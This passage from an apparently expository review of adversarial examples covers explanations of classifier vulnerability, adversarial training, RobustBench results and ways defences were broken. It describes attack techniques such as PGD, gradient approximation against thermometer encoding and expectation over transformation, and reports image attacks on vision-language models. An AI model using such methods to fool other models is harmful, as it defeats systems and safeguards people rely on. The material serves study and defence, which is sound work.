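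This account also explains transfer, since separately trained networks would pick up the same predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photos. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from those photos. Transfer is harder to explain if adversarial examples are only defects of individual models. The blog post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares models with such defects to hastily written programs, which would be unlikely to share the same bug.

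### Replies to the relabelling experiment

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, independently reproduced the relabelling result. The disagreement was about how to interpret that result.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of features that people can see. He trained a simple classifier using only ten features that he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the randomly relabelled data, so part of the original result probably comes from robust features. The leakage is more important than he suggests, because the total accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%. The 88% he uses for comparison appears to be the Restricted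 ImageNet figure. On the data relabelled by a fixed rule, his classifier reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage can't explain that result.

A new network can also learn from wrong labels when the images are unperturbed. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, had it label the CIFAR-10 training photos, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A second network trained only on these mistakes reached 49.7% accuracy on clean photos. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels recognised 91% of real digits. He concludes that wrong labels carry information about the network that assigned them, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of copying one network into another.

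Ilyas and his co-authors answer that the copying works only because the first network's features are useful. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a "frog", a second network trained on that label still learns that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true.

Nakkiran's reply is the most informative, because he built adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn. His method pushed one network towards the wrong category while keeping ten other networks right:

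minimise L(f, x, y_target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y_true)

where L is the loss, f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, he compared these examples with ordinary ones:

| Result | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fooled a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on relabelled photos: clean photos given the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
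| After training on relabelled photos: clean photos given the label implied by the fixed rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last row shows how often the new classifier learned from the misleading visible content and called a clean cat a deer. Nakkiran's perturbations gave it almost nothing else to learn. They fooled their target network nearly every time but didn't transfer to others, so some adversarial examples are defects specific to one network. The failure to transfer also supports the link that Ilyas and colleagues drew between transfer and useful patterns.

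Even with ordinary PGD, the new classifier in Nakkiran's experiment relied on visible features more often than on non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues report the opposite preference in their own data. Nakkiran used a different attack and perturbation budget, so how much networks prefer non-robust features seems to depend on the set-up.

One experiment with black and white pictures shows how a defect can arise. A network was trained on 10,000 pictures, 10% of them deliberately mislabelled, until it had memorised nearly all of them. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test picture. When training stopped after one pass through the data, before the network had memorised the wrong labels, the network was robust.

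Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that some do, so fixing every defect in a model would still leave it vulnerable. The experiments support this weaker claim well, but the original paper's title suggests a stronger one.

It remains unclear what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful more broadly. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of pictures from them alone. This test is stricter than predicting ten labels,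 so a pattern could fail it and still be useful to a classifier.

### High dimensions and limited data

Some theorists argue that vulnerability is close to unavoidable when inputs have very many dimensions. If the values in a picture vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier gets 1% of such pictures wrong, then at least half of all pictures lie within an L2 distance of 2.33 of an error. This holds whatever shape the region of errors has. With 268,203 values, a typical picture lies about 518 from the centre, so an attacker could turn at least half of pictures into errors by moving them less than half a percent of that distance.

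Photographs don't resemble independent random values, however, and Ilyas and colleagues point out that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. High dimensions may limit how robust a classifier can be, but they don't explain why ordinary training produces classifiers that are so much less robust than those produced by other training methods.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a simple model in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with √d, where d is the number of values in each example. This square root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photo and about 518 for a picture with 268,203 values.

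A classifier trained on a single example learns a weight for each input feature, and most of each weight is noise. The small correct parts add up over thousands of features, which is enough to classify clean data, but an attacker can exploit the noise in every weight. Resisting the attacker takes more training examples, which average out the noise.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a new network trained on perturbations that exploit noise would learn nothing about real photos, and in the relabelling experiment it learned a good deal. The two accounts are still compatible, because a network that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each picture and so should need more pictures.

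*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) makes a geometric argument by comparing the images that networks and people place in the same category. It estimates the number of dimensions, or independent ways of varying, among all the images that a network confidently assigns to a category. For several kinds of network, this number is orders of magnitude higher than for the natural images that people place in the category. The number of images grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each dimension allowed only two distinguishable settings, 100 extra dimensions would multiply the number of images by 2¹⁰⁰. Nearly all the images that a network confidently calls a cat would then be unrecognizable to a person, and some of them would differ only slightly from any given photo of a dog.

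An older result fits this picture. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a digit classifier, and it gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the images. The 2026 paper argues that solving adversarial examples requires reducing the network's number of dimensions to the human level. That may be right, but the comparison describes how networks differ from people without explaining why training produces the difference.

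### Accuracy against robustness

If non-robust features help to predict the label, a network that stops using them should lose accuracy. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.25% to 90.83% and raised accuracy under attack (at an L2 budget of 0.5) from 0% to 70.9%.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which such a loss is unavoidable. The label is 1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and 10,000 faint ones. The strong feature equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each faint feature is random, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 times the label, so on its own it is almost no help in predicting the label. The average of all 10,000, however, has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its expected value is three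 standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still 90% accurate. But the faint features now average 0.03 in the wrong direction, and the accuracy of the classifier that relied on them falls from 99.9% to 0.1%.

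In the example, any classifier that gets a share δ of clean inputs wrong can get at most 9δ of attacked inputs right, however it combines the features. A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs can therefore get at most 9% of attacked inputs right.

But the conclusion is built into the task, because the robust feature is set to be wrong 10% of the time. People label photographs almost perfectly from what they can see, which suggests that robust evidence in real photos is much more reliable than that. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the gaps between pictures of different categories in standard datasets and found them wider than twice the usual perturbation budget, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those pictures exists in principle. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe a task with a perfectly accurate and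 perfectly robust solution that ordinary training misses and robust training finds.

Accuracy does fall in practice, but these objections suggest that much of the loss comes from limited data and current training methods and is not inevitable. Proving that it is inevitable would require showing that the robust evidence in real photos is not enough to make the label certain.

### Whether people can be fooled too

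If perturbations carry real evidence about a category, they might influence people as well. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) tested this. The researchers computed perturbations on ten networks at once, with an added first layer that imitated the eye, and let each pixel value change by up to 32 out of 255. They showed people each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on controls with the same perturbation turned upside down, so the perturbation did not merely make the pictures harder to see.

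The perturbation budget was twice the largest in the 2016 photo tests, and people had almost no time to look. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of one picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even at budgets as low as 2 out of 255. The perturbation slightly biased people's forced choices but didn't make anyone mistake the picture for a cat, an error that networks make with high confidence.

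Perturbations can have larger effects on people when they are computed on adversarially trained networks. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found that small perturbations of this kind often changed the category people named, while perturbations of the same size computed on ordinary networks barely changed what people reported seeing. The account of Ilyas and colleagues would predict this, since a network deprived of non-robust features has to use patterns closer to those that people use. The finding also means that human vision is less stable than researchers had assumed, so a model that agreed completely with people would still not be completely robust.

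### Too many features in too little space

Recent explanations look inside the network. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet categories using an internal layer of 512 numbers. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, the network reads the strength of feature j as

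aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

A network's reading for one feature includes interference from other features that overlap with it. An ordinary picture activates few features at a time, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose 200 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1. The reading for "cat" rises by 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, though none of the 200 features has changed much and the picture contains nothing that resembles a cat.

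Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the superposition, and the average interference in ordinary networks was about twice that in robust ones. But the robust networks often resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would suggest.

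Gorton and Lewis found weaker evidence in ResNet-18. Robust versions were easier to reconstruct with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into separate features. They take this as a sign of less superposition and couldn't think of another explanation. But a robust network may use fewer patterns in the first place, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect. It would then have less to pack in, and lower superposition would be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. Gorton and Lewis consider superposition a possible primary cause of adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet test this by changing superposition directly in a real network.

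Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more modest claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it. In their toy networks, they could calculate the most damaging perturbation using only the overlaps between features. The perturbations that the PGD attack found pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random perturbations score about 0. As the arrangement of features in two networks became more alike, attack transfer between them rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers, most of which they had given an artificially narrow layer to force superposition.

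### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these accounts are compatible. Linearity describes how small changes accumulate, while non-robust features and superposition are both accounts of what accumulates. Memorised mistakes can add weaknesses specific to one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes this mixed view, distinguishing adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which depend on blind spots in one set of weights.

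The mixture may also explain why Bailey and colleagues' image hijacks failed to transfer to other models, unlike the perturbations that fool commercial models. The hijacks may exploit peculiarities of one network, as Nakkiran's examples do, but nobody has run the relabelling experiment on them.

Overfitting alone is the least plausible general cause of this vulnerability. If it were the cause, models should become harder to fool as their training data grows, but commercial models with enormous training sets remain easy to fool.

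The non-robust features and superposition explanations are harder to tell apart, because both predict that adversarial examples will transfer between networks trained on similar data. Gorton and Lewis claim that superposition can even explain the relabelling result, because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. To test this, researchers could repeat the experiment with perturbations computed on one network and train a second network whose features overlap very differently. The second network should still learn from the perturbations if they contain patterns that predict the label in real photos, but it should learn little if they work only through the first network's overlaps.

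## Training networks to withstand attacks

One direct defense is adversarial training, which means attacking a network while it learns and training it on the altered images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits in 2014. A few months after their printed photos fooled Inception v3, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to that network and ImageNet (*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016).

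### One-step training on ImageNet

The researchers trained on 50 machines, each handling 32 images at a time. For 16 of the 32, the program computed an adversarial version using the network's current weights and put it in place of the original. It then adjusted the weights to reduce

Loss = [ Σ_clean L(Xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · Σ_adv L(Xᵢ_adv, yᵢ) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

where L is the loss on one image, m = 32 is the number of images, k = 16 is the number of adversarial ones and λ = 0.3 is the weight each of those receives. The denominator is 20.8, of which the adversarial images contribute 4.8, so they had about 23% of the influence on training. Earlier work on small datasets had made every image adversarial, but the mixture worked better on ImageNet.

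To reduce computation, they used a one-step version of the least-likely-class attack. Networks trained with a single perturbation size ε resisted only attacks of that size, so they drew a new ε between 0 and 16 (on the 0 to 255 scale) for each image. Training on random noise instead gave no protection.

This table gives top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation images:

| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
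|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, least-likely class | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step, least-likely class | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
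| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The defence appears to stop the one-step attack almost completely, and it lowers accuracy on clean images by less than one point. It gives almost no protection against iterative attacks, and the defended network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under the basic iterative method. The researchers also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit.

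They were somewhat reassured that iterative attacks transferred poorly. Between ordinary networks at ε = 16, 47% to 59% of successful one-step examples also fooled a second network, compared with 9% to 15% for the iterative least-likely-class method. An attacker without access to the network might therefore have to use one-step attacks, which adversarially trained networks resist. Within a year, the Tsinghua team's momentum method weakened that argument by making iterative attacks transfer well.

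### When the attack gives away the answer

In one version of the experiment, the researchers both trained and tested the network with the fast gradient sign method, and the attack raised the network's accuracy instead of lowering it. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of adversarial ones at ε = 8.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. The fast method computes its perturbation from the image's true label, and a single step is a simple, predictable transformation. A network trained on many such images can learn to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't need the true label and with iterative attacks, presumably because iterative perturbations are more varied. When they rechecked the digit classifier from 2014, they found that it had leaked too, but only on 79 of 10,000 test images at ε =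 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, too few for anyone to notice.

The explanation may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect even when the attack never uses the true label, and argues that it is a natural result of training on one-step examples. Its measurements suggest that this training can reshape the loss around an image so that a step meant to raise the loss lowers it. Under either explanation, a high score against a one-step attack is poor evidence that a network is robust.

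### What ensemble adversarial training repaired

A network can reduce its loss on one-step adversarial examples by learning to classify every image within the perturbation budget correctly, which is hard. Its loss can instead become sharply curved near each training image, so that the gradient measured there no longer points towards the damaging perturbations. The attack then produces weak examples that the network classifies easily, and training appears to have succeeded. This is a form of the gradient masking that Papernot and colleagues had described.

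*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that networks trained with one-step attacks had misleading gradients. Adversarial examples computed on a different network fooled them more often than examples computed on the networks themselves. Adding a small random step to the image before measuring the gradient also made attacks computed on the networks themselves much stronger, because it moved the image away from the point where the gradient was misleading.

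To remedy this, they computed some of the training examples on other networks that had finished training. The network being trained can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify them. This greatly improved resistance to one-step attacks transferred from other models, but the network remained vulnerable to an attacker who has its parameters and takes many steps.

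### Training against the worst perturbation

Madry and colleagues took on that attacker directly in 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective as

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{δ∈S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and S is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on each image, and the outer problem is to find the weights that minimize the average loss under these perturbations. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so training uses PGD, the iterative attack with a random start, to approximate it.

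With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, one training step goes like this:

1. The program takes 1,024 or 2,048 photos and attacks each with PGD, using ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
2. It runs the altered photos through the network, computes the gradient for the weights, and changes the weights to lower the loss.

After each weight update, adversarial training discards the altered photos, because perturbations that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues also used TRADES, a loss function that includes the clean photos and penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and altered versions.

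By one estimate, a step of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, and a rough count gives nearly the same figure. An ordinary step has three parts that take similar amounts of computation: running the images forward through the network, passing gradients back through the layers, and computing the gradients for the weights. An attack step needs only the first two. If each part counts as one unit, ten attack steps take 20 units and updating the weights on both clean and altered images takes 6, for a total of 26 units instead of 3.

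### The record of robust accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the main steps were:

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017–18 | Training against PGD | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
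| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photos | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra data | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2024 | Network and dataset sizes chosen by scaling laws | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, applied after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |

By 2023, better synthetic photos had raised the record to 70.7%, and a modified network design had raised it to 71.1%. Much of the improvement since 2019 has come with more or better training images, as one would expect from the analysis by Schmidt and colleagues. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so improving one did not require sacrificing the other.

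The last entry was still the best in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of the leaderboard's 186 defended models. MeanSparse processes a network that has already had adversarial training. Here that network has the same design as the one Bartoldson and colleagues trained, and may well be the same one. No model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024.

On ImageNet, the adversarially trained Inception v3 of 2016 had 7.5% accuracy at ε = 4/255 under the iterative least-likely-class attack. The best entry Bunzel found, a MeanSparse version of the Swin-L network, has 62.1% at the same budget and 78.8% on clean images. The comparison probably understates the progress, since the newer network was tested with AutoAttack, which is harder to withstand. But attacks in the printing experiment worked best at 16/255, four times this budget, and attackers now use 16/255 against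 commercial models. A good score on this leaderboard therefore doesn't show that a network would resist either kind of attack.

### How far more computation can go

By 2024 the best defended network still misclassified more than a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 photos, on a task with only ten categories and pictures 32 pixels wide. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether bigger networks and more data would close the gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic photos, and fitted the results with a formula of the form

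L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training photos, and L a loss that combines clean and adversarial performance. Increasing N or D shrinks one of the first two terms, but E remains however large both become. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic photos resemble real ones.

According to the formula, the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more photos with the same total computation, reached 71.6% instead of 70.7%. A much larger training run then set the 73.7% record.

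The long-range prediction was that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. That is close to a billion times the computation used for the record network, which needed somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong by a large factor, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, human performance would still be out of reach with this method.

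### Photos that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that accuracy would stop at 90% because some attacked photos had really changed category. They showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 test photos, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. If the people and GPT-4 would get all the other 7,371 right, the people's average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling, and GPT-4's would be 85.3%.

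The researchers judged 727 of the photos invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer, for instance because a horse had come to look like something else. Without the invalid photos, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate rises to 96.5%.

The study is small, and all three people belonged to the research team. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions of these photos, so the attack doesn't explain all of their errors. The perturbations targeted the network, so 90.5% doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them. The close match with the predicted ceiling could be partly luck.

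The central finding is still convincing because anyone can look at the photos. It agrees with Gaziv and colleagues, who found that perturbations computed on robust networks change what people see. An L∞ budget of 8/255 is supposed to guarantee that the object stays the same, but it doesn't when the attack targets a strongly defended network on tiny photos. This fault in the test therefore explains some, but not most, of the gap between 75% and 100%.

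The CIFAR-10 record has risen by only 1.6 points since that study. This fits the study's prediction that scaling the existing methods would be impractical, but researchers may also have lost interest in the benchmark as vision-language models became dominant.

### Whether more ordinary data helps

Companies already train on billions of photos, so robustness would be easier to achieve if scale alone produced it. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 published vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested the models on ImageNet pictures altered with random changes of colour and brightness, two kinds of semi-transparent geometric pattern, inserted objects, and common defects such as blur, as well as on a set of artistic renditions. An attack succeeded if it made a model misclassify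 a picture it had previously classified correctly.

The average success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. But larger models usually also have more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, they got

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

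Increasing the number of training images from 1.2 million to 22 billion is associated with an estimated fall of about 13 percentage points in the attack success rate, but only 2 points after accounting for model size. Most of the apparent benefit of more data therefore comes from model size or something correlated with it. The choice of images may matter more than their number. Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against the most robust model, DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and slightly more often against models trained on about 155 times as many.

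None of these attacks used a gradient or searched for the weak points of a particular model, so the study is better evidence about robustness to unusual pictures than to an attacker. The researchers acknowledge that gradient attacks might show a different trend, and such attacks still fool commercial models.

### Spending computation on the answer

A defender can also use extra computation after training, when the model answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that letting a reasoning model think longer drove the success rate of many text attacks towards zero. The improvement was smaller on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images with perturbations of up to 16/255, where the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39%.

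*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that extra computation helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input. If so, adversarial training should make later reasoning more useful.

They tested three versions of the open model LLaVA. One had no adversarial training, one had a light version applied to its image encoder (FARE), and one had adversarial training throughout (Delta2). Each model had to pick the right label for each Attack-Bard picture from 30 options, either immediately or after reasoning for up to 500 tokens.

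| Model | Clean, immediate | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, immediate | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked pictures, reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the undefended model, 9.5 for FARE and 11 for Delta2. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two as benefits, because the first fails a strict test of statistical significance. But with 200 pictures, 6.5 points is 13 extra correct answers and 9.5 points is 19, so the difference between the models is much less certain than a pass-or-fail test makes it seem. Two larger undefended models support the hypothesis better. Reasoning added 10.5 points on clean pictures and 5 on attacked ones for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, and 5 points on clean pictures and 0.5 on attacked ones for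 Llama-3.2-Vision-90B.

In a harder test, the attacker had full access to the model and used PGD to make it misidentify an object's shape, colour or texture. The researchers added computation crudely, by repeating a correct description of the object in the prompt, along with an instruction to trust the text over the image. At a perturbation budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA, from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. At 16/255, the average for FARE rose from 18.8 to 27.2, and no attack on Delta2 succeeded within 100 steps.

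This is the clearest evidence for the hypothesis, but the practical gain is modest because sixty-three steps take an attacker little more effort than twenty-five. However, the attacks on Delta2 had to make more visible changes. To make Delta2 label a football a cube, PGD had to give the ball a boxy shape, whereas noise was enough for LLaVA.

The researchers also let a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, use thousands of tokens to think about each picture, but it became significantly more robust only after they had adversarially trained its image encoder. That fits the later result for Claude Opus 4.6, which the frequency-domain attack fooled at least as often in thinking mode as without it. So far, reasoning seems to supplement robust perception rather than replace it.

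### The price

Adversarial training with fewer gradient steps takes less computation but can fail against larger perturbations. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares ten-step training with N-FGSM, which adds random noise and then takes a single gradient step. On CIFAR-100, a small-photo task with 100 categories, the one-step method reached 22.7% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, and the ten-step method reached 23.8%. At 32/255, the ten-step method reached 4.1% and the one-step method fell to zero. Adding a penalty during training raised the one-step result to 3.5%.

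Defences reduce clean accuracy by more than is apparent from most papers on them, which seldom report what an undefended network would achieve. Bunzel compared defended networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. About half of the matches are approximate, but with exact matches only, the loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Bunzel also compared defended networks with the best ordinary network of any kind, which gave average losses of up to 29.5 points. That figure also reflects differences in size and training data, so the matched comparison is fairer. The loss in 2016 now seems to have been under one point because the defence stopped only weak attacks.

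Even full adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kind of change used in training. On a CIFAR-10 photo, shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74. An attacker limited to that L2 distance could instead shift every value in a 4-by-4-pixel patch by 64/255. Training under an L∞ limit of 8/255 never includes such a change. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten defended CIFAR-10 networks.

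The same limit appears with visible changes. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard classifier, on pictures, half of which were overlaid with a coloured geometric pattern. The network then came close to human accuracy on patterns of other shapes, sizes and orientations, but this protection did not carry over to a colour scheme it had not seen.

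## Testing and proving claims of robustness

A robust accuracy of 75% means that the attacks in the test failed on 75% of the pictures, but a better attack might succeed on some of those. Users need to know the share of pictures on which no perturbation within the budget would cause an error, and researchers can rarely compute it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the exact calculation is intractable even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a bound that is far too high.

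### Hiding the gradient leaves the errors in place

An attack can fail because the network makes no mistakes on pictures close to the original, or because it makes mistakes that the attack can't find. Gradient masking makes these mistakes harder to find but doesn't remove them.

OpenAI's 2017 post explains this with a thought experiment. A classifier can report probabilities, such as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat, or only its top answer, "airplane". If it reports probabilities, a tiny change to the picture changes them slightly, and the attacker can use the gradient to find which changes make "cat" more likely. If it reports only the top answer, a tiny change almost never alters the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to choose which changes to make.

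A defender who tested the classifier with PGD before and after this switch would see its robust accuracy jump. But the classifier would still put every picture in the same category as before, so every adversarial example that used to fool it still would. An attacker could find many of these examples by training a smooth substitute model, attacking it, and relying on transfer, as Papernot and colleagues did with online services.

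Nobody would sell this switch as a defence, but more elaborate designs can have the same effect without their inventors noticing.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference whose inventors claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

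One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, values of 0.66 and 0.69 on the 0 to 1 scale both exceed the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, so both become 1111110000. The code therefore has no slope between thresholds and jumps at each one. Its inventors wanted to break up the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Under an attack they designed to test the defence, their network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, and 80% when they added adversarial training.

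Their own results showed that adversarial pictures computed on a different network lowered the 80% accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attack had evidently missed many errors.

To attack the network, Athalye and colleagues ran each picture forward through the real encoding. When they computed the gradient backwards, they replaced each on-off entry with a ramp that is zero below its threshold and rises steadily above it. The resulting slopes are slightly wrong, but over many steps they lead the attack to a picture the network misclassifies. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0%, and it was only 1% at half the perturbation budget. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. This version had learned to resist only the weak attack it was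 trained against.

Other defences altered each picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one version was wrong for the next. The inventors of one such defence, which resizes and pads the picture, dismissed an attack over all the random choices as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle, needs only a sample of those choices, and it lowered the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

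The paper also lists signs that masking has distorted a test. A one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or an attack without access to the model may do better than one with it. Random guessing may find errors that a gradient-based attack missed. The success rate may stop rising as the budget grows, or stay below 100% even when the attacker can change the picture without limit. A competent attack would always succeed in that last case, because the attacker could replace the picture altogether.

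### Thirteen more

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences. In twelve cases the inventors agreed that the attack worked, and in one they didn't reply.

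The researchers picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they did so before knowing which would fail, and they reported every result. If a fifth of such defences were sound, thirteen drawn at random would all fail only about 5% of the time.

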